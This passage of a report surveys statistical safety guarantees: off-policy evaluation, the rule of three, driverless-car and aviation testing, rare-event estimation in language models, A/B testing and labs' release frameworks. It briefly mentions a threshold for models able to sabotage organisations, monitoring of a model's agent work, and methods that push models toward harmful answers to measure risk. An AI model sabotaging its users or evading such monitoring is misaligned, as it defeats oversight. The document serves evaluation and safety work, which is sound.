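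Landesberg and Narayan tested this on their five systems, using old answers from one system to evaluate the others. Estimates based on importance weights ranked pairs of systems correctly only 38 to 47 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1 percent of the data to above 80 percent but did not fix the rankings, because the old system had rarely written the kinds of answers typical of the others and reweighting could not supply the missing information. When they generated new answers and scored them with the calibrated judge, they ranked 94 percent of pairs correctly.

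This objection therefore applies to off-policy evaluation but not to the safety test in High-Confidence Safe RLHF, which also uses new answers. A developer can privately run a new language model on old prompts, whereas a hospital cannot try a new treatment policy on past patients. Old records still matter when harm depends on what people do with an answer, such as whether a patient follows bad advice. Researchers are looking for alternatives to weights for such cases. *OTROPE* (2026) shows in a simulation that weighted estimators do poorly when old and new answers barely overlap, and it corrects for the difference between them without using their probabilities.

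A list of prompts is not enough to test an agent that carries out tasks using software and websites, because its actions change what it encounters next. The developer needs an environment that responds to the agent, and records of past runs are a poor substitute. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such records often come from a mixture of agents whose action probabilities are unknown, so importance weights cannot be calculated. Its method trains a simulator on the records and runs the new agent there. Any error in the simulator affects the estimate, and a bound based on the number of simulated runs does not account for that error.

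A developer could define a distribution of tasks and environments in advance, much as Jang and colleagues did for factories with their deployment contract, and treat each complete run as one case. The guarantee would be valid for agents that stay within those conditions. But an agent with internet access will encounter websites, files and people that the contract does not describe, and no evaluation can sample situations that nobody anticipated. The best available protection is to restrict what the agent may do, as Meta did with its bidding system, which does not depend on a statistical guarantee.

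### Model size and use by laboratories

Large laboratories have used parts of this approach. Chittepu and colleagues mention Meta's Llama 2, which had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which also combine separate signals for the two. They describe their own method as the first in this line of work to include statistical uncertainty and so provide a high-confidence guarantee. Neither the 2025 paper nor its 2026 successor reports use by a company, though private use is possible and one member of the 2025 team worked at Sony AI.

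The High-Confidence Safe RLHF experiments used models of up to 3 billion parameters and ran on four graphics cards. They used public data and involved no real users, and the team published its code. Related work on certification used larger models, up to 8 billion parameters for the judges in Lamb and colleagues' work and 70 billion for BEAVER, but those projects certify behaviour and do not train a model under a pessimistic limit.

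The test can be run on a model of any size, but it is unknown whether the pessimistic training would work as well on a much larger model. A failed test would also be more expensive for a larger model, because the laboratory would have paid for the training and would have to keep its previous model in service. The laboratory could run the test without adopting the training method, which would avoid most of the cost of changing how it builds its models.

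## Rare failures and the number of trials they require

A safety test on 4,000 prompts can show that fewer than 1 percent of a model's answers are harmful. If a failure could kill someone, users and regulators may want a limit closer to one in a million. The number of trials needed to establish such a limit does not depend on the system's size or training, so the same calculation applies to language models, cars and aircraft.

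### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of all other uses. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

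This result is known as the rule of three. After 4,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.075 percent, or 750 failures per million uses. High-Confidence Safe RLHF reserved 4,000 prompts for its test, so it could not have certified a lower rate of harmful answers even if human judges had found every answer harmless.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails at most once per million uses requires about 3 million trials without a failure. Raising the confidence level to 99 percent increases this to 4.6 million, whereas making the limit ten times stricter increases it to 30 million. Each failure during the test also increases the number of trials required.

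| Failures observed | 95 percent upper bound after n trials | Trials that show a rate of at most one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

Before the test begins, the developer has to choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. If a company plans 3 million trials but extends the test to 4.7 million when it sees one failure, its chance of approving a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit is about 7.6 percent instead of 5, because it has given itself a second attempt.

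The shortest test also rejects many good systems. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows would complete 3 million trials without a failure only 22 percent of the time. If the company ran 17 million trials and allowed up to ten failures, the same system would pass about 75 percent of the time.

### Driverless cars

Carmakers faced this problem before the developers of language models did. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover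 that distance. A single death would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles.

Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven itself about 1.3 million miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test for them.

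*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that similar estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposed a 95 percent upper limit for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has since covered almost that distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo put the reduction at 82 percent (*Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, Slashdot,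 2026). The two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Chance cannot explain such a large difference. If the human benchmark is right, even the 95 percent upper bound on Waymo's crash rate is about 80 percent below it.

The benchmark is harder to check than the crash count, but an outside study supports the same conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

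The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold, and with one death the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, 60 percent above the human rate. The benchmark may also be too lenient because it includes motorcycles. Kalra and Paddock note that leaving them out would lower the human rate and so increase the distance required. Waymo has 95 percent fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), which makes a low death rate more plausible but does not put an upper bound on it.

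Waymo could collect this evidence only by putting its cars on public roads without drivers, which exposed other road users to the risk before anyone could measure it well. The fleet now adds 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, but 8.8 billion would take 44 years.

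The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how driving experience has changed the way the company builds its AI, so the early miles come from a different system than the one now in use. If Waymo released a new version every month, each would drive about 17 million miles. Even if a version had no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 18 per 100 million miles, more than 16 times the human rate. A month's driving would still produce about 11 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 63, and that is enough to show a reduction of about 70 percent for that version alone.

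An overall rate can hide differences between places as well as between versions. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to the insurance institute's average.

An injury rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. If several driverless cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway but hit no one, a count of injury crashes would not include this event. The event would also cast doubt on the assumption of independence. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake in the same unfamiliar situation, so a million miles driven by a thousand similar cars may provide less information than the formula implies.

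### Why testing cannot show the lowest failure rates

Aviation has much stricter limits. Engineers commonly cite a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is not excessive. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

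Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a program would run for 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which describe how evidence should change an observer's beliefs. If an engineer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours is

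t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million. An engineer who is confident that it will last a million hours must have been nearly as confident before the test.

Both papers examined ways of reaching a stronger conclusion from less testing. One is to correct each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. The improvement slows over time because testing finds the most frequent faults first. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data from several large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so confidence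 in the corrected program requires another long run without failures.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would produce, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Butler and Finelli add that testing can easily miss this dependence. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, and the engineers might conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it was. A developer who multiplies the failure rate of a language model by that of a separate safety filter also assumes that their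 failures are independent.

A good track record doesn't provide enough evidence either. If nothing else is known about a development method that has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, the probability that it will fail on the next is still one in 12. A mathematical proof can give much stronger assurance, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the strictest requirements.

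Butler and Finelli calculated, however, that about 1.3 years of testing could show that a system receiving one input a day meets the one-in-a-billion requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second. Looking back on their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is accurate and whether the software that checks the results can recognise a failure. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since that depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford.

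According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of safety-related software, most strongly at its highest safety level. The standard also recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Regulators therefore rely on other analyses for the strictest claims. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even expensive analyses of this kind are often wrong.

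This limits what any guaranteed learning method can offer, because a safety test at the end of training and a calibration set both depend on the number of trials. These methods can certify that a harm is uncommon, but for the rare disasters that worry regulators most, they need more trials than most developers can run before release. A tighter inequality would not reduce that number much, because the rule of three is already exact apart from rounding.

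### Rare behaviour in language models

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in that a developer can run many identical copies at once, so generating 3 million answers is practical. Judging the answers is harder. An automatic judge that wrongly flags 4 percent of harmless answers would produce 120,000 false alarms that people would have to check. If the judge also missed a tenth of the harmful answers, the bound on the failure rate would rise only from 3/n to about 3.3/n, but the developer would have to know how often the judge misses such rare harm.

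One in a million may also be too high a rate for a popular model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a behaviour this rare may still occur thousands of times a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such behaviour from a small test. For each prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it gave one. For a specific harmful sentence, they could calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, so they could measure tiny values without waiting for the sentence to appear.

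They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of prompts. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory predicts that the negative logarithm of this probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces harm once in a million answers, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce harm in about 0.2 percent of answers, and the worst of 100,000 in about 1.7 percent. The method fits this trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

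Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and made forecasts for several Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the test sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

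Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, but a valid 95 percent upper bound may be too low at most 5 percent of the time. They leave uncertainty estimates to future work, so their method gives a useful warning but no guarantee. They also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. They checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but using 1,000 test prompts to forecast failures among a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

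Other researchers estimate a small probability by making the failure more common and then correcting for the change. The correction uses importance weights, but here the developer chooses the distribution that produces the data. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts, and a modified copy gives it once in ten. The developer counts each such answer from the copy as one hundred-thousandth of a failure. A thousand attempts with the copy then produce about 100 such answers and an estimate close to the original model's true rate.

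Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied this idea to inputs. They tried to estimate how often random text would make very small models, of one to four layers, choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling searched for inputs that produced the token and reweighted them. Activation extrapolation fitted a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and estimated how much of it would lead to the token. Both did better than ordinary sampling. Importance sampling was generally the more accurate, but it has to find at least some of the failures, which may be as hard as attacking the model.

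Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a new method on the same small models. It starts with a large set of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. If a tenth of the states survive each of nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failures and so estimated zero, while the best extrapolation method from 2024 tended to overestimate. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu state that it does not formally certify safety and that nobody has tested it on models of modern size.

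Other work in 2026 moved to complete answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweights the results. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes the model's weights for the same purpose. According to the paper, the estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely produces some of the original model's failures. A developer might then see many harmful answers and still greatly underestimate the risk. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* uses the unmodified model and concentrates sampling on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the failure.

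These three methods estimate the risk for one prompt at a time, so a developer would still need to know how the risk varies across the prompts that users will send. Parulekar and Liu suggest using more precise estimates of rare probabilities in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. That would make each data point more accurate, but the forecast would still depend on the trend continuing beyond the worst prompt in the test.

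## Statistical guarantees in commercial online experiments

Online businesses routinely use A/B tests to get statistical guarantees about clicks and purchases, which are common enough to measure with a few thousand trials. Software randomly assigns each visitor to the current version of a page (A) or a new version (B), and the company compares the results. Since chance alone decides who sees which version, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the new version.

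A test on a standard platform amounts to a safety test on fresh data. The company decides in advance how long the test will run, for example two weeks. At the end, it launches the new version only if the measured improvement exceeds a set multiple of the estimate's likely random error. With δ at 5 percent, a new version that is no better than the old one has about a 5 percent chance of being launched.

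### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The 5 percent applies to a single check at the planned end. But dashboards update constantly, and people who want a quick result often stop a test as soon as it looks significant, a practice known as peeking. Each check gives random variation another chance to cross the threshold. If the two versions perform equally well, two evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5 to about 8 percent, five checks raise it to 14 percent, and twenty to 25 percent. (Separate tests would raise it faster, but here each check reuses the earlier data.)

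*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) reports that peeking at interim results can more than double the error rate in a test with 10,000 visitors, a common size. Someone who kept checking forever would eventually get a false alarm, because random variation will at some point cross any fixed significance threshold. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the same problem at Netflix, where developers checking new software repeated statistical tests designed to be used once, hoping to catch faults early. The resulting false alarms can send developers looking for faults that do not exist.

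### Confidence sequences and their extra width

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that software recalculates as data arrive. The probability that every interval contains the true value is at least 1 − δ. An ordinary 95 percent interval's guarantee holds only at one sample size chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the company can check the results after every visitor and stop the experiment at any time.

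For an average over n visitors, one widely used version is

estimate ± σ × √( (2(nρ² + 1) / (n²ρ²)) × ln(√(nρ² + 1) / δ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the individual results. The analyst sets the constant ρ beforehand, and it determines the sample size at which the sequence is tightest compared with an ordinary interval. Suppose that about 10 percent of visitors buy something, so that σ is 0.3, and that the analyst sets ρ² to 0.0008, which suits a test with about 10,000 visitors. The table compares the 95 percent margins.

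| Visitors | Ordinary interval, checked once (percentage points) | Confidence sequence, checked at any time (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.86 | ±3.65 |
| 10,000 | ±0.59 | ±0.91 |
| 100,000 | ±0.19 | ±0.31 |

At 10,000 visitors, the confidence sequence is about 1.55 times as wide as the ordinary interval. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the company needs about 2.4 times as many visitors for the same precision.

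Confidence sequences also partly solve the problem of unplanned retries. If a candidate narrowly fails, the developer can collect more data on it and test it again, as often as necessary, without adjusting the threshold. Confidence sequences do not help a developer who changes the candidate after each failure.

The formula above is asymptotic, so its error rate may exceed the chosen level in a small sample. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) provides versions whose guarantees hold at every sample size and whose margins shrink almost as fast as those of ordinary intervals.

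### Use in commercial testing platforms

Johari and colleagues' method went into a commercial platform with thousands of clients in January 2015. Their paper leaves the platform unnamed, but one of them advised the testing company Optimizely and the other two had worked there. They wanted to give users the same simple dashboard as before, with numbers that stayed valid however often anyone looked. Customers therefore did not have to learn a new procedure or give up their habit of peeking. (The method's proof assumes a particular statistical model of the data, which real data may not fit.)

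Adobe, where researchers had developed the 2015 bounds for off-policy evaluation, later built confidence sequences into two products, Journey Optimizer and Customer Journey Analytics. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) explain that they chose asymptotic confidence sequences because exact ones need stronger assumptions, give wider intervals and require a different formula for each problem. The asymptotic formula needs only counts, averages and variances, so it runs quickly on very large databases.

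In simulations, the confidence sequence needed two to three times the sample of a fixed-length test to detect the same improvement equally often. That comparison assumes the company knows how large an improvement to expect. If the company plans for an improvement half the size of the real one, a fixed-length test uses four times the necessary sample, and the confidence sequence will usually finish sooner.

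Maharaj and colleagues also compared the two methods on 2,089 real tests by Adobe's customers. With peeking, 901 of them were significant under the ordinary method. Of these, 593 were also significant under the confidence sequence, and the other 308 were inconclusive. Maharaj and colleagues take this as evidence that peeking leads to wrong conclusions, which is probably true of some of the 308. Others may have been real improvements that the wider interval could not confirm. The true effects in these tests are unknown.

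In its product documentation, *Understand statistical calculations*, Adobe tells customers that they can monitor results continuously and safely stop or continue a test at any time. The software calls a test conclusive when the confidence for at least one new version passes 95 percent, and it applies a stricter standard when a test has more than two versions. Adobe also warns that the intervals are generally wider than those of a fixed-length test and presents this as the trade-off for being able to look at any time. Because a standard product includes confidence sequences, this kind of guarantee has reached routine use, the highest grade of adoption, though Adobe's version is approximate.

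However, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) write in *Let Them Peek* that fixed-length tests are still the norm. They work at Meta, where product teams need a decision by a set date. A confidence sequence reserves part of δ for checks after that date, which will never happen, so it is more cautious than necessary. They prefer a group sequential design, a method from clinical trials that allows a limited number of planned checks with adjusted thresholds. This design detected improvements most often in Adobe's simulations, but Adobe had rejected it because many analysts look at the same test and nobody can plan or record all their checks.

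Perini and colleagues explain why large platforms rarely use group sequential designs either. People are reluctant to accept a method that changes the platform's established rule for the final decision. The standard formulas also treat each day's data as independent, although many of the same users return from one day to the next. Their design corrects for returning users and keeps the established decision rule. Across about 2,000 online experiments, it reduced the average length from 14 days to about 8. The permitted false-alarm rate was 10 percent, which suggests how much error a company will tolerate when a mistake does little harm.

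The guarantee also depends on people stopping a test when the design calls for abandoning the new feature. If the feature's owner keeps the test running, the feature gets extra chances to pass that the calculation did not account for. Perini and colleagues therefore want software to enforce the decision.

### Why companies prefer a live test to old data

The 2015 advertising experiment shows how much data a live test saves. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one 0.086. Suppose that a company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this improvement in a one-sided test with δ at 5 percent. If the variance of the clicks equals their average, as is typical of counts of rare events, the number of trajectories needed for each version is

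(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0765 + 0.086) / (0.086 − 0.0765)² ≈ 11,000

The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. The off-policy certificate needed 2 million trajectories.

Part of this gap arises because the A/B test relies on a normal approximation, whereas the certificate used an exact bound. A live test can also use an exact bound, the empirical Bernstein inequality, but it then needs about 99,000 trajectories per version if a trajectory can contain at most 20 clicks.

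| Method | Trajectories | People who receive the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test, one check | 11,000 per version | 11,000 |
| A/B test with a confidence sequence | roughly 22,000 to 33,000 per version | 22,000 to 33,000 |
| A/B test with an exact bound, one check | about 99,000 per version | 99,000 |
| Off-policy certificate | 2 million | none |

Even with an exact bound, the live test needs only about a tenth as many trajectories in total. The remaining difference comes mainly from the importance weights, which a live test doesn't need because visitors experience the new policy. The company also doesn't need to know how often the old policy chose each action. Maharaj and colleagues note that companies often don't record the probabilities with which they assign visitors to versions, and designed Adobe's method to work without those probabilities.

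A live test gives thousands of people a policy whose effects nobody has measured. If the new advertising policy had been worse than the old one by the same 0.0095 clicks per trajectory, a test on 11,000 visitors would have lost the company about 105 clicks. A company would be unlikely to collect 2 million records to avoid that loss. The same test of an insulin calculator would expose thousands of patients to possibly dangerous doses. Medical researchers run randomised trials only with patients' consent and after earlier evidence of safety. The certificate is therefore most valuable where a live test is unacceptable, and those fields usually have far less data than a large website.

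### Off-policy evaluation at Adobe and Microsoft

In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) summarise several years of Adobe's research on off-policy evaluation, including the tests on bank advertisements. They describe the certificate as a way to inform a business manager before costly A/B testing or deployment, so it would not replace the live test. They also call systems that plan a series of recommendations for each user "in their infancy" in industry. Most recommendation systems treat each visit as a separate decision, so few companies had the kind of policy the certificate was designed to evaluate.

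There appears to be no public record that Adobe put the certificate into a product, though research on the subject continues there. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), one of whom works at Adobe Research, say in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* that theory gives practitioners only limited guidance on choosing an estimator. Jeunen and Ustimenko, writing from experience at ShareChat, give a more basic reason for low adoption. Importance-weighted estimates have theoretical guarantees, but their confidence intervals are "too wide to be useful for practical decision-making".

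Microsoft went further with off-policy evaluation in products, though only for single-step decisions. In January 2016, it began using contextual bandits to choose news articles for readers of its website MSN. Agarwal and Langford, of Microsoft Research, report that clicks rose by 26 percent. Microsoft later sold the technology to other companies as Azure Personalizer. A customer's application sent Personalizer a list of possible items and information about the user, received a choice, and later sent back a score from 0 to 1 for how well that choice had worked.

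Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology* describes two features for reducing risk. Offline evaluation used a customer's past data to compare different ways of training the system. Customers could set how often Personalizer tried something other than its preferred choice, so that the data covered the alternatives these comparisons needed. In apprentice mode, users always saw the application's existing choice while Personalizer learned in the background. The customer could compare the existing system's average reward with an estimate of what Personalizer would have earned.

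The apprentice-mode measures that Microsoft lists are averages and ratios without a confidence level, so they provide no statistical guarantee. They also have an overlap problem, because users never saw the items that only Personalizer would have chosen. Even so, in *Real World RL with Vowpal Wabbit and Azure Personalizer*, Taymanov told a 2022 workshop that off-policy evaluation had given data scientists the confidence to put machine learning into production. An unbiased estimate from a large amount of data may have been enough assurance for these data scientists.

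Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer customers in September 2023 and scheduled the service's retirement for 1 October 2026. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is retiring several Azure AI Services* reports that the company gave no reason, and suggests that it may have wanted to concentrate on more strategic products. In *Alternative to Azure Personalizer AI service*, a Microsoft employee recommended another Azure service to a customer who asked about replacements, but did not explain the decision. Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026* lists the same retirement date for Anomaly Detector and Metrics Advisor, two services for spotting unusual data. This suggests a broader reorganisation, and the retirement is not evidence that off-policy evaluation had failed. Microsoft also directed customers to an open-source version of the software.

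*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, by Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, three of them at Microsoft, combines off-policy evaluation with confidence sequences. It gives exact bounds on a new policy's value that remain valid while the current policy is still running and learning. The width of these bounds depends on how much the weighted rewards actually vary, not on the largest possible weight. In a procedure called gated deployment, a company could monitor the bounds and switch to the new policy as soon as they showed it was better.

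This would provide a high-confidence guarantee without exposing anyone to the new policy as a whole, although users would still see some of its actions whenever the current policy chose them. Microsoft's list of Personalizer terms does not mention gated deployment, and it is unclear whether the company has used it in any product.

### Staged rollouts and automatic rollback

Software companies also limit risk by releasing changes gradually. In a staged rollout, a new version might go to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone. The first stage is often called a canary test. If the new version performs worse, the company restores the previous version, which is called a rollback. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes this process as vital quality control for streaming companies and reports that Netflix has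 used sequential tests as part of it.

Neither a staged rollout nor a rollback has a proved statistical error rate by itself. A staged rollout limits how many people a fault can reach, and a rollback limits how long the fault lasts. Software can trigger a rollback automatically when, say, the error rate exceeds 2 percent, but the chance of a false alarm is unknown unless a statistical test supports the rule. If the software checks the rule continuously, the test must remain valid under repeated checks.

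Netflix added such a test to the release process for some of its apps. Lindon and colleagues compare a random group of users on the new version with another on the old one. They examine the whole distribution of each measurement, because an average can hide harm to a minority. For example, users with slow connections suffer most if videos take longer to start. Their method uses exact confidence sequences, so the chance of a false alarm stays below the chosen level at every sample size, as long as the measurements are independent and conditions stay stable during the test.

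In one case, a fault stopped videos from playing on several types of device, and the test detected it after 11 seconds. In another, the test took 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. Both tests had a permitted false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Netflix's earlier tests would have needed 30 minutes or more. The system alerted the developers, but Lindon and colleagues do not describe an automatic rollback.

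A test that never raised an alarm would have no false alarms, so a low false-alarm rate does not show that a release is safe. Netflix therefore has a second rule, under which a test ends without an alarm only when a confidence bound shows that any deterioration is smaller than a tolerance the developer has chosen. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the bound would show that the share of videos with a delay above any given length had risen by less than 2 points. At 99 percent confidence, the formula guarantees that the test will reach a conclusion after at most about 370,000 measurements per version, and it often does so sooner.

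This second rule works as a safety test, though it is not called one. Netflix can use the rule because it collects many measurements quickly and can restore the old version if something goes wrong.

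## How AI laboratories decide that a model is safe enough to release

Netflix can undo a bad release within minutes, but a laboratory that releases a dangerous language model may be unable to undo the harm, for example if someone has already used the model to make a weapon. The leading laboratories have therefore published frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one requires. They run many tests before a release and calculate confidence intervals for some of the results, but the final decision depends on people's judgement of all the evidence.

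### Anthropic's process

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds for its Claude models. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The third threshold covers models with enough access and skill to sabotage the organisations that rely on them. The fourth, for automated research, is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

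In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 has strict filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is limited to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports five kinds of automated biology test and the score that would count as notable on each.

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
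|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | at least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA designs that evade screening | success with all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| RNA sequence design and prediction | above three quarters of 57 skilled people | above |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | better than a standard protein model | better |

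The last two tests concern the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic decided that the model falls short of it, mainly because when experts tried to plan attacks with the model's help, it produced few original ideas, went along with weak plans and made errors that only a specialist would catch. The expert panels were small, and their members did not always agree. Two of three chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it a score of zero.

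Anthropic no longer runs its earlier task-based tests for automated research, because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. The most important evidence was its staff's experience working with the model, which did not seem close to replacing them.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

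### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach this level.

OpenAI released Astra even though the model had reached its Critical cyber threshold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the new restrictions included stricter isolation and encryption of the stored model. OpenAI also began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent, including during training, and planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework had called for a halt to further development at the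 Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not rule out a release.

Google DeepMind's framework covers four main areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. According to the newsletter *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 added "tracked" levels, which trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, reports that a model at a critical level needs a safety case before general release. A safety case is a written argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve it. An earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

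The table compares these processes with the parts of a guaranteed method.

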